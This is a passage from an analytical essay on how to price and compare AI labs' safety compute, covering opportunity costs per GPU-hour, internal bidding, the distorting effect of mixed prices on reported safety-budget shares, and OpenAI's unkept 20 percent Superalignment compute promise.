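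Forecasts of *g* are also unreliable because revenue growth is uneven. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly 150 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 44 percent from the second to the third. A lab that priced a summer delay by extrapolating from the spring would have greatly overestimated the cost. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects growth to pick up again.

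The assumption that progress is proportional to hours is probably too strong as well. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12 and 23 percent. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. A safety team that takes 1 percent of a lab's research hours may therefore displace only the least promising experiments, without delaying the next model.

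Their finding also means that an analyst could easily exaggerate the value of a training hour. If the final run uses a tenth of the research hours, dividing a model's profits by that run's hours alone makes each hour look ten times as valuable as it was.

Amodei gives another reason why the last hours are worth less than the average. He says returns to training compute are logarithmic, meaning each doubling brings the same improvement. If a lab uses *H* hours and a doubling is worth *D* dollars to it, one more hour is worth *D* / (*H* × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69. With *D* at $10 billion and *H* at 2.5 billion, that hour is worth $5.77. If the lab later uses twice as many hours and a doubling is still worth $10 billion, one more hour is worth $2.89.

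A lab's decisions may be a better guide than any of these formulas. Serving used at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, even though the company was short of capacity for customers. If its managers divided the chips sensibly, they must have thought the last hour of research was worth at least as much as the revenue it displaced. That would make a displaced research hour worth about as much as the last hour of serving, perhaps $5.88.

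This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between research and serving, and some chips suit research better. Managers who believe that powerful AI is near may also value research more than any sales forecast would support. The estimate would then fairly measure what the lab thinks it gives up without reliably predicting the money it will lose.

### Queues and internal bids

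A lab could learn more from its own waiting list for compute. If safety evaluations keep a cluster busy for two days while three other teams wait, managers could ask what those teams would have achieved with the two days. This is easier than estimating the value of an average training hour.

A long queue shows that chips are scarce when they are free, but not how much teams value them. Teams ask for free hours that they would give up if they had to pay even a dollar for them, so a lab needs some kind of bid to find out what the chips are worth.

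Google's 2009 auctions for ordinary computing capacity show that a company can collect such bids. Suppose an AI lab did the same with three blocks of 1 million GPU-hours, and four teams each wanted one. The product team bids $9 an hour, the training team $7, the safety team $6 and a team testing new model designs $4. The first three win, so the safety team displaces work worth $4 an hour, the losing team's bid. The average revenue from serving, $11.75, does not affect this value.

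Teams would have to bid with something they could also spend on other things. Bids in credits that only buy compute would show how teams rank their projects, but not how many dollars they would give up. A lab could fix this by letting teams spend the same budget on either chips or staff, so that a team bidding $4 for a GPU-hour would be giving up $4 of salaries. The bids would still depend on how much money executives gave each team, as they did in the auctions of the 1960s.

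Labs don't need to publish individual bids, which could reveal their research plans. The average price of the last block sold each quarter would replace most of the guesses about margins, elasticity and delay.

### A range of estimates

| Work displaced | Main assumption | Per GPU-hour | 1,000 H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Same return as GPT-5, $0.40 per dollar | $0.94 | $0.7 million |
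| Research | New models add $1 billion a month to profit | $2.40 | $1.8 million |
| Serving | 30% margin, average hour | $3.36 | $2.5 million |
| Serving | 80% margin, elasticity of 2 | $5.88 | $4.3 million |
| Serving | 80% margin, customers waiting at current prices | $11.75 | $8.6 million |
| Serving | 85% margin, customers waiting at current prices | $15.67 | $11.4 million |

For a busy lab in 2026, a reasonable estimate of the displaced work's value is about $2.35 to $11.75 per GPU-hour, with a middle guess near $6. The lower end is the rental price, and labs were still trying to rent more chips at that price or higher, so they presumably expected the extra hours to be worth at least as much. The upper end assumes an 80 percent margin and a paying customer ready to use every hour the safety team gives back.

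Both conditions can fail. At a 75 percent margin, the top of the range falls to $9.40, and for a lab with OpenAI's margin in late 2025 it would be about $3.40. If the safety team mostly displaces experiments that researchers can postpone, the cost may be below $2.35 even at a lab with very profitable products.

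## How the price changes the apparent size of a safety budget

Suppose a lab runs 1 million H100-equivalents all year, which gives it 8.76 billion GPU-hours. That size is realistic for a leading developer, since Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are 996,000 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The lab uses 2 percent of its GPU-hours, or 175.2 million, for safety. It also spends $5 billion a year on staff, including $0.2 billion on safety staff.

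### One year at three prices

| | Amortized cost ($1.20) | Rental price ($2.35) | Displaced revenue ($11.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | $0.21 billion | $0.41 billion | $2.06 billion |
| All compute | $10.5 billion | $20.6 billion | $102.9 billion |
| Safety compute and staff | $0.41 billion | $0.61 billion | $2.26 billion |
| All compute and staff | $15.5 billion | $25.6 billion | $107.9 billion |
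| Compute share | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Spending share | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Compute's part of the safety budget | 51% | 67% | 91% |

The value of the safety compute varies almost tenfold across the columns, though the research is the same in each. A lab that wanted to look generous could announce $2.06 billion, and a critic could reply that the true figure was $0.21 billion, even if both agreed on the number of GPU-hours.

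The split between compute and staff in the first two columns is plausible. Compute is 68 percent of the lab's spending at the amortized cost and 80 percent at the rental price. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that compute made up about 70 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. At MiniMax and Z.ai, which have published detailed accounts, compute was 79 percent and 73 percent, respectively, of spending on compute and staff.

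The last column is less realistic for the whole lab. No lab of this size could earn $102.9 billion a year by moving every chip to serving customers, because it would run out of customers at current prices. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and its fleet was probably larger than this one.

### Why the compute share stays at 2 percent

Let *h* be the lab's safety hours, *H* all its hours and *p* the price of an hour. Safety's share of the value of the lab's compute is

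(*p* × *h*) / (*p* × *H*) = *h* / *H*

Safety's share of a lab's compute spending is 2 percent whether an hour costs $1.20 or $11.75, because the same hourly price applies to both the safety compute and the total.

The spending share also includes staff, and *p* doesn't apply to them. If *s* is spending on safety staff and *S* is spending on all staff, the spending share is

(*p* × *h* + *s*) / (*p* × *H* + *S*)

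which is the same as

*w* × (*h* / *H*) + (1 − *w*) × (*s* / *S*)

where *w* = *pH* / (*pH* + *S*) is compute's part of the lab's total spending. The spending share is therefore a weighted average of the compute share, 2 percent here, and the share of staff spending that goes to safety, 4 percent here. A higher price gives more weight to compute, which is why the spending share falls from 2.6 to 2.4 to 2.1 percent and gets closer and closer to 2. If compute were free, it would be 4 percent. No price can push it outside the range from 2 to 4 percent.

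The spending share would rise with the price if the lab gave safety a larger share of its chips than of its staff spending. Suppose it spent $0.05 billion on safety staff, or 1 percent of its staff spending. The spending share would then be 1.7 percent at the amortized cost, 1.8 percent at the rental price and just under 2.0 percent at displaced revenue. If safety's shares of chips and staff spending were equal, the spending share would be the same at every price.

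Anthropic has published safety's share of its research compute for one sample week in July 2026. Safety received 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development (R&D) and 12 percent of its compute for AI-driven R&D, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company's draft prospectus doesn't disclose how much it has spent on safety research.

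The choice of price doesn't change that 6 percent, but it greatly changes the dollar figure. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and all of that compute counts as R&D, safety research used about $360 million of compute at the prices Anthropic paid. At its 85 percent gross margin, Anthropic could have earned about $2.4 billion by using the same chips to serve customers, if there had been enough demand.

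That figure is a share of the compute for training, research and internal use, which took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. Safety research would therefore be roughly 4 percent of the total. Any classifiers and monitoring that the company counts as part of serving would be extra.

### When the price doesn't cancel

The price cancels out only if every hour has the same price. Suppose the lab's fleet is half H100s and half H200s, both renting for $2 an hour in January, and the safety team uses 20,000 of the H100s. If rents then rise by the amounts Asianet Newsable reported in October, 35 percent for H100s and 160 percent for H200s, an H100 rents for $2.70 an hour and an H200 for $5.20. When each chip is counted at its own rent, safety's share of the lab's compute falls from 2 percent to 1.4 percent, even though the team still uses the same chips.

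The drop reflects what other users will pay for the H200s. The lab does as much safety research as before, and safety's share of H100-equivalent hours is still 2 percent.

Dollar shares in company accounts have the same weakness. Anthropic's 66 percent is a share of spending, and it equals the share of hours only if research and serving use equally expensive compute. If researchers mostly use older, cheaper chips, their share of the hours is higher than 66 percent.

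### How 2 percent becomes 15

This lab's safety budget is $2.26 billion at displaced revenue, and its total spending is $15.5 billion at amortized cost. Both figures are correct, but their ratio, 14.6 percent, is not the share of the budget that the lab spends on safety, because it counts an hour of compute at $11.75 when the safety team uses it and at $1.20 in the total.

Repeating the calculation for every team in the lab reveals the error, because the shares add up to almost 700 percent instead of 100 percent. Including the safety hours in the total at $11.75 doesn't help much. The result is still 13 percent, because the other teams' hours remain at $1.20.

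It is easy to mix prices when using real data, because a lab's accounts record total spending as what it paid, while someone arguing that safety is a sacrifice will naturally count lost revenue. A critic can make the opposite mistake by dividing the amortized cost of safety compute by total compute valued at displaced revenue, which gives 0.4 percent.

Smaller mismatches are harder to notice. If an analyst prices the safety hours at October's median advertised rate of $3.53 and the whole fleet at the $2.35 contract price, the compute share comes out at 3 percent instead of 2. A 3 percent share does not look suspicious, so a reader would have to check both prices to find the mismatch.

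Comparing a loss with a cost can still be useful. An investor might want to know that the lab gives up $2.06 billion of revenue for safety compute while its total costs are $15.5 billion. But the lost revenue isn't one of those costs, so dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give safety compute's share of the lab's budget.

### Chips and researchers

The price also changes the apparent makeup of the safety budget. When compute is priced at amortized cost, the lab's safety spending is half chips and half researchers. Pricing it at displaced revenue raises the chips' share to nine-tenths and cuts the researchers' share to one-tenth.

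Suppose each safety researcher costs $1 million a year. The lab then has 200 of them, with an average of 100 H100-equivalents each. A researcher's chips cost $1.05 million a year at $1.20 an hour, about as much as the researcher. At $11.75 an hour, they cost $10.3 million. The $1 million for one more researcher would pay for about 95 chips running all year at the lower price but fewer than 10 at the higher.

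These figures could lead managers to different decisions. If chips are cheap, it makes sense to let researchers run every experiment they can think of. But if a GPU-hour costs the lab $11.75, hiring someone to make the experiments more efficient could pay for itself many times over. An engineer who cut the program's chip use by 5 percent would free 8.76 million GPU-hours, worth $10.5 million at amortized cost or $103 million at displaced revenue.

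But the 91 percent in the last column exaggerates the imbalance, because it is based on what the chips could have earned but only on what the lab pays its safety staff. Safety researchers could often work on products or training instead, and a lab that pays someone $1 million presumably expects their work to be worth more than that. If the safety staff's work were worth three times their pay, they would count for $0.6 billion, and compute would be 77 percent of the safety budget. At 9.8 times their pay, the same multiple as for the chips, compute would be 51 percent again.

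The spending share would also return to 2.6 percent, because multiplying all of the lab's costs by the same number leaves every share unchanged. So the share falls from 2.6 to 2.1 percent only because chips become more expensive relative to people. An analyst who values both chips and people at their best alternative use might find that the share hardly changes.

### Fixed dollars and fixed hours

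Price changes over time are a separate problem, because they can change how much research a safety team can do. Suppose the lab gives its safety team $412 million a year for compute, enough for 175.2 million hours at $2.35 an hour. If the price rises 40 percent to $3.29 and the budget stays the same, it buys 125 million hours, 29 percent fewer.

In general, if the budget grows by a fraction *b* and the price by a fraction *π*,

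new hours / old hours = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *π*)

With *b* at zero and *π* at 0.4, the ratio is 1 / 1.4, or 0.71. If the lab raised the budget by 10 percent, the team would still lose 21 percent of its hours. To keep the hours constant, the lab would have to raise the budget by 40 percent, to $576 million. It could then announce that it had added $165 million to safety spending, even though the team had no more compute than before.

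Rental prices have moved sharply in both directions since 2023. One-year H100 contracts cost about $3 an hour in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and $1.70 by October 2025. A safety team with a fixed dollar budget could have rented about 76 percent more hours in October 2025 than in 2023. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, and the same budget would have rented only 28 percent more hours than in 2023. The team's compute would have risen and then fallen sharply even though the lab never changed its safety budget.

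A rise in market rents doesn't always reduce the hours a safety team can buy. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rates they had agreed two or three years before. If a lab with such a contract charges its teams what it pays, a fixed dollar budget still covers the same number of hours. The same is true if a lab owns its chips and charges straight-line amortized cost. But if the lab charges for the revenue it gives up, the team can lose hours even when rents are flat. An increase in the gross margin from 80 to 85 percent would raise the hourly charge from $11.75 to $15.67, and a fixed budget would buy 25 percent fewer hours.

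Fixing the number of hours protects the team from price changes, but its share of the lab's compute still shrinks as the lab's fleet grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. At that growth rate, a safety team with a fixed allocation that started the year at 2 percent of the fleet would end it with 0.4 percent. It would need 4.5 times as many chips to keep its 2 percent share.

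### What higher compute prices do to safety

So far, the lab has kept either its budget or its hours fixed when the price rose. A company competing with others might instead change how much compute it buys and how it divides that compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models that choice.

In the model, several developers compete to build a potentially dangerous AI system, and each decides how much to spend on safety and how much on performance. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance spending raises the developer's chance of beating its rivals. A more capable system may also be harder to make safe. The developers want to win and care about safety only because a disaster would deprive them of the rewards of winning. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing only its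 own spending.

When the developers are identical, higher compute prices make a disaster less likely if and only if "the production of performance scales faster than the production of safety." Suppose every developer doubles its spending on both, and performance improves by 80 percent but safety by only 40 percent. A price rise then makes the race safer, and cheaper compute makes it more dangerous. If the two percentages are swapped, the effects are reversed.

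Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to reality. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as their number of parameters grew, but they note that scaling with parameters isn't the same as scaling with compute. The finding is also old and comes from much weaker systems. If safety research needs a growing share of compute as models become more capable, as many people who worry about AI risk expect, expensive compute is preferable under the model.

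The price in this model is what developers actually pay, so an analyst who revalues a lab's safety compute from $1.20 to $11.75 an hour doesn't change anyone's incentives. A rise in market rents does, but only for compute the lab has yet to buy. In the model, a price rise can improve safety because developers also cut back on performance. But if the hypothetical lab with the fixed dollar budget has already secured its fleet and merely charges its safety team the higher market price, the 50 million hours the team gives up go to other work, perhaps including capability research. The lab then does less safety research without cutting back on performance.

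Unequal prices have less intuitive effects. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the chance of disaster as low as you like, because its rivals give up on risky attempts to catch up. A modest subsidy can increase the risk. If a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals gets cheaper compute, they may do less safety work to keep up, and the added danger can outweigh the benefit of its own extra safety work. Helping the careful developer is typically better if its rivals think safety is trivially easy, but even this can fail when every developer, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

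These results are weaker than "if and only if" suggests. The paper finds the equilibria numerically and tests each claim at many combinations of assumptions, which it acknowledges is not a strict mathematical proof. Each developer in the model also makes only one choice, so the model leaves out how a race develops over several years. A lab that valued safety for its own sake might behave differently. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen says that attaching conditions, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably be much better than changing prices alone.

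The model also has no customers using compute during the race. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, includes them, but studies a single regulated lab with a committed stock of chips. The lab must take any extra safety compute from serving customers or from capability research, and Gan measures each option by the services customers lose. Taking chips from serving reduces services immediately but doesn't delay better models. Customers wait longer for better models if the chips come from capability research. They also wait longer for the chips that the lab can move from research to serving once its models reach the scenario's top capability level.

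Whether it is cheaper to take chips from customers or from capability research depends mainly on how much compute customers would get after that point. In Gan's baseline, taking them from customers is cheaper if customers would end up with more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. Otherwise, taking them from research is cheaper. If a lab spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, as Anthropic does, research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it freed. Delaying research costs less at such a lab because the lab does so much of it.

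The exact threshold is less reliable than the general argument. The threshold comes from a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically over 18 months, and Gan says the numerical results depend on judgments about risk.

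## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It didn't say how many chips that was or when researchers would get them.

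Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that "compute secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to at the time, plus everything it had ordered. He said 20 percent was large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger share could make people doubt whether it could still train leading models. He didn't promise to keep the share at 20 percent as OpenAI bought more chips. Wiblin, another podcast host who interviewed Leike that summer, described the promise more loosely as 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources.

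### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work then told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). The team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which executives revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

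Five of the sources said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the problems had existed from the start. The team published one well-known set of experiments, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

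In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team had only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, citing four people who had worked on the team or closely with it (passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips." When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool."

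Most of these sources are anonymous, and some of the four may be among Kahn's six. But Leike complained publicly about compute, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. In the quoted passage, the company disputes only the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for profitable work. So the evidence is strong that the team got far less compute than it expected, but the figure of 1 to 2 percent is less certain.

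### Did the promise cover the whole company?

In a US Senate letter in the summer of 2024, five senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), which gives no actual percentage. Altman then posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company," NDTV reported.

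Critics said this rewrote the promise. The 2023 announcement supports part of what Altman said. OpenAI dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute," so work outside the Superalignment team could count. But OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make ChatGPT and other current models safer, and nothing in the announcement suggests that this existing work would count toward the 20 percent.

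The difference matters because OpenAI already had many more people doing ordinary safety work than it had on the new team. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people were working on aligning current products, while his own team had about 20. If all of their compute counted, OpenAI might have met a 20 percent target without giving the Superalignment team any extra chips.

OpenAI's new agent monitoring shows how much the definition could matter today. According to The Next Web, it covers all inference with Astra, as well as training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, a figure unrelated to the 20 percent in the promise. OpenAI's chief financial officer puts the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 in *A business that scales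 with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). A fifth of the 2023 amount is 0.04 gigawatts. Monitoring 0.2 gigawatts of inference, about a tenth of the 2025 total, would use the same power. On the company-wide reading, OpenAI could therefore keep its promise with a safeguard it needs for its products anyway.

Evidence from Kahn's sources shows that the team OpenAI had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem couldn't get the chips it asked for. The sources were talking only about that team, so their evidence can't show that the whole company fell short.

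### Twenty percent of what, and when?

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. The promise could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

To convert these readings into GPU-hours, we can assume that OpenAI had secured 100,000 H100-equivalents by July 2023. The company hasn't published the number, but 100,000 is plausible because Epoch AI estimates about 386,000 for the end of 2024, and Friar's figures imply that OpenAI's compute, measured in power, tripled from 2023 to 2024. Running 100,000 chips for a year gives 876 million GPU-hours.

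| Reading | GPU-hours in each of the first three years | GPU-hours in the fourth year | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 175.2 million | 175.2 million | 700.8 million |
| 5% every year | 43.8 million | 43.8 million | 175.2 million |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 8.8 million | 148.9 million | 175.2 million |

A team that expected 20,000 chips from the start might therefore have been entitled to only 1,000 of them until July 2026. Leike told Filan that one reason to begin slowly was that the team still had to figure out how to use so much compute wisely. But that doesn't explain why managers turned down requests for particular projects. OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year, so a large allocation in the fourth year could only have gone to someone else.

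The reported 1 to 2 percent doesn't settle which of these amounts the team got, because the sources gave it as a share of the company's compute without saying at what date. In this example, 1 to 2 percent of the 2023 stock would be about 9 to 18 million GPU-hours a year, well below the 5 percent reading. The same share of a fleet three times as large would be 26 to 53 million, which could satisfy that reading. Both ranges are far below 20 percent a year.

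The promise has become much easier to keep as OpenAI's fleet has grown. By the end of 2025 the company had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so giving safety researchers 20,000 would take just over 1 percent of them.

### Pricing the readings

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. The figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include forecasts for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess part of the research figure, because OpenAI spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years" and reported $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Assuming three years would raise the total to nearly $8 billion.

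One percent of $7 billion is $70 million, 5 percent is $350 million and 20 percent is $1.4 billion. These amounts give a sense of scale, but they overstate the size of a promise tied to OpenAI's 2023 compute, because they are percentages of the much larger amount it used in 2024. By Friar's figures, the 2023 fleet used a third as much power as the 2024 fleet. If cost is proportional to power, the 2023 amounts would be a third as large.

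| Share promised | Cost if taken from all 2024 compute | Cost if taken from compute at the 2023 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $70 million | $23 million |
| 5% | $350 million | $117 million |
| 20% | $1.4 billion | $467 million |

The lower figures are a little too low because, under Leike's definition, the promise also included chips on order. If by July 2023 OpenAI had already ordered half of the capacity it added in 2024, it would have secured 0.4 gigawatts, and 20 percent of that would cost about $930 million a year.

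The New Yorker valued the promise at potentially more than $1 billion. At the 2023 level, 20 percent every year would cost about $1.9 billion over four years, and 5 percent every year would cost $467 million. The magazine's figure therefore fits the reading of 20 percent every year better, unless OpenAI had a lot of chips on order.

All of these are rental valuations, because OpenAI owned almost no AI chips in 2024. It rented them from cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, whose charges covered hardware, buildings, energy and profit. An outsider would need Microsoft's records to calculate an amortized cost. The charges also reflect the contracts OpenAI had then, so multiplying the hours by a 2026 rental price would change the apparent value of a promise made in 2023.

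The displaced revenue would have been higher than the cost of the compute. Epoch AI considers a 50 percent margin on serving plausible for 2024, and at that margin each dollar spent on serving compute brings in two dollars of revenue. The $1.4 billion of compute would then have displaced $2.8 billion of revenue, about three quarters of the $3.7 billion OpenAI earned that year. Friar writes that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster, but as chief financial officer she has an incentive to tell investors that. OpenAI probably could not have found so many more paying customers in one year at the same prices.

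### When an hour on an old chip is worth less

If most of the team's compute really was on the oldest cluster, a count of GPU-hours overstates what it received. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for rated speed, but chips can also spend time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. An older cluster may lag further behind in some of these respects (rated speed, memory speed and the speed of connections between chips) than in others.

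Suppose an older chip calculates at a third of an H100's speed, reads its memory at 60 percent of the speed, and exchanges data with other chips at an eighth of the speed. Let *c*, *m* and *x* be the times that calculation, memory and exchange need for one step of a job. If they overlap perfectly, the slowest one determines how long the step takes:

*T* = max(*c*, *m*, *x*)

Dividing *T* on the H100 by *T* on the older chip gives the value, in H100-hours, of an hour on the older chip. The times below are invented and are in milliseconds.

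| Job | H100 (*c*, *m*, *x*) | Older chip (*c*, *m*, *x*) | H100-hours per older GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small training run | 6, 3, 2 | 18, 5, 16 | 0.33 |
| Large training run | 6, 3, 4 | 18, 5, 32 | 0.19 |
| Sampling a model's answers | 1, 6, 1 | 3, 10, 8 | 0.60 |

A team that uses 1,000 of the older chips for a month uses 730,000 GPU-hours, the same number as a team with 1,000 H100s. On large training runs, though, those hours are equivalent to only about 137,000 H100-hours. The usual conversion by rated speed would give 243,000.

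Memory matters too. If a model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, researchers have to split it across several chips, which then have to exchange more data. The experiment may be impossible on a small or badly connected cluster. A team studying how to supervise very capable models would often have this problem because it needs to run those models.

It isn't clear whether the reported 1 to 2 percent is a share of chips or of computing power. If it's a share of chips, and the team's chips were half as fast as OpenAI's average, the team had only 0.5 to 1 percent of the computing power. If the sources already allowed for slower chips, the figure needs no further correction for speed.

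The low quality of the chips also affects how much OpenAI gave up. Suppose a new chip could earn $4 an hour from customers, but an old one only 50 cents, because the company's best model is slow and expensive to serve on it. OpenAI then loses 50 cents an hour by giving the safety team an old chip. That is a small sacrifice, but the revenue a chip could earn doesn't measure the value of the experiments the team couldn't run. That value depends on what the researchers would have learned with better chips.

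Old chips don't always have such a low opportunity cost. Friar says OpenAI now trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume products on cheaper infrastructure. At a company that works this way, an old chip may be well suited to serving a popular product. Giving old chips to the safety team could then reduce revenue and still leave the team unable to run its most important experiments.

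### Hours, dollars or a share

A lab can promise safety compute as a number of GPU-hours, an amount of money or a share of its total compute, and the choice determines who loses when compute becomes scarcer. Suppose a lab expects to have 100,000 H100s next year at $2 an hour each and wants its safety team to have 20,000 of them. It could promise 175.2 million GPU-hours, about $350 million or 20 percent of its compute. Then the rental price doubles, and suppliers deliver only 80,000 chips.

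| Promise | Chips for the safety team | Chips for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 175.2 million GPU-hours | 20,000 (no change) | 60,000 (25% fewer) |
| $350 million | 10,000 (50% fewer) | 70,000 (12.5% fewer) |
| 20 percent | 16,000 (20% fewer) | 64,000 (20% fewer) |

If a lab promises its safety team a fixed number of GPU-hours, the rest of the lab bears all of the risk. If it promises dollars, the safety team bears the price risk, assuming the lab charges it the new rent. A promised share of compute spreads a shortage proportionally across the lab, and it is the only one of these promises that automatically gives the safety team more chips when the fleet grows.

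OpenAI's promise was in effect a fixed number of GPU-hours, because the 20 percent applied to a fixed stock of compute. That should have protected the researchers from rising prices. But it also meant that their share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company grew, and someone reading the promise literally could argue that OpenAI owed them only chips from 2023, however outdated those were by 2027. Promising H100-equivalent hours, with a minimum standard for memory and networking, would have avoided the problem of old chips.

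A promise in GPU-hours is probably the easiest to check. An auditor would need the logs of safety jobs, the types of chips they ran on, and a rule for which projects count. To check a promised share of compute, the auditor would also need the lab's total compute, which labs usually keep secret. An auditor could check a promise in dollars against bills, but the lab sets the prices it charges its own teams, so it could keep the promise with half the chips by doubling those prices.

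OpenAI now has outside assessors who might do such an audit. In November 2026 it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes the access it is giving Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. ITPro doesn't list counting safety teams' compute among the assessors' tasks.

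### What no price can repair

The choice of price matters less here than the meaning of the promise. For an H100-hour in 2024, the amortized cost from the earlier example is $1.20, a typical rent is $2, and the displaced revenue at a 50 percent margin is $4. The highest is a little over three times the lowest, whereas a team entitled to 20 percent in its first year would get 20 times as many GPU-hours as one entitled to 1 percent.

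Using a single price for all chips can't change the proportion by which OpenAI fell short, because the same price applies to both the compute it promised and the compute it provided. Pricing each type of chip separately would partly correct for the old hardware, but it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI owed 20,000 chips or 1,000, or whether compute for making ChatGPT safer counted towards that total.

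Money can't make up for the delay either. The team wanted to solve its problem by mid-2027, and it needed early results to decide what to try next. If OpenAI provides the remaining compute in the final year, the total may match the promise in GPU-hours or dollars, but the researchers will have little time to act on what they learn.

The four years end in July 2027. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the GPU-hours it has counted towards the promise each quarter, broken down by chip type and kind of safety work. It wouldn't have to put a price on those hours.

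## Comparing labs that own, rent and let out compute

Suppose five labs each run the same safety experiments, using 100 million H100-equivalent hours in a year (about 11,400 H100s running continuously). They would record very different costs because they get their compute in different ways. Google designs many of its own chips, Meta mostly buys them, OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and SpaceX owns chips and lets some out to other labs.

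### The same work on five sets of books

At the amortized cost of $1.20 an hour, Meta's safety hours would cost $120 million. SpaceX would record the same amount for the same chips. A lab that rents at $2.35 an hour would pay $235 million for the same number of hours.

Google's cost is harder to estimate because it makes its TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) mainly for itself and its cloud customers, so they have no ordinary purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4, introduced in 2021, cost Google $2,203 to make, and that an equivalent GPU would have cost it $12,119. On those figures, Google saved about 82 percent by making its own chip.

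Google probably saves less on the server and network than on the chip itself. By the same paper's averages, the chip is about half of the $40,000 cost of an installed H100. If Google saves 82 percent on that half and nothing on the rest, an equally fast machine costs it about $23,600. Spread over four years, with energy included, that comes to $0.73 an hour.

| Lab | How it gets its chips | Cost per hour | 100 million hours |
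|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs them | $0.73 | $73 million |
| Meta | Buys them | $1.20 | $120 million |
| SpaceX | Buys them and lets some out | $1.20 | $120 million |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Rents them | $2.35 | $235 million |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what the companies spend. Using the companies' own depreciation schedules would widen the gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, depreciates servers over six years, which would lower Google's figure to $51 million, while Meta's 5.5-year schedule would lower its figure to $89 million.

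Two labs can record different costs for the same kind of chip. When Google runs a safety evaluation on one of its TPUs, its cost is what it spent to make and run the chip. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, so its bill for the same evaluation also includes Google's profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, but outsiders can't convert this to an hourly price without a chip count.

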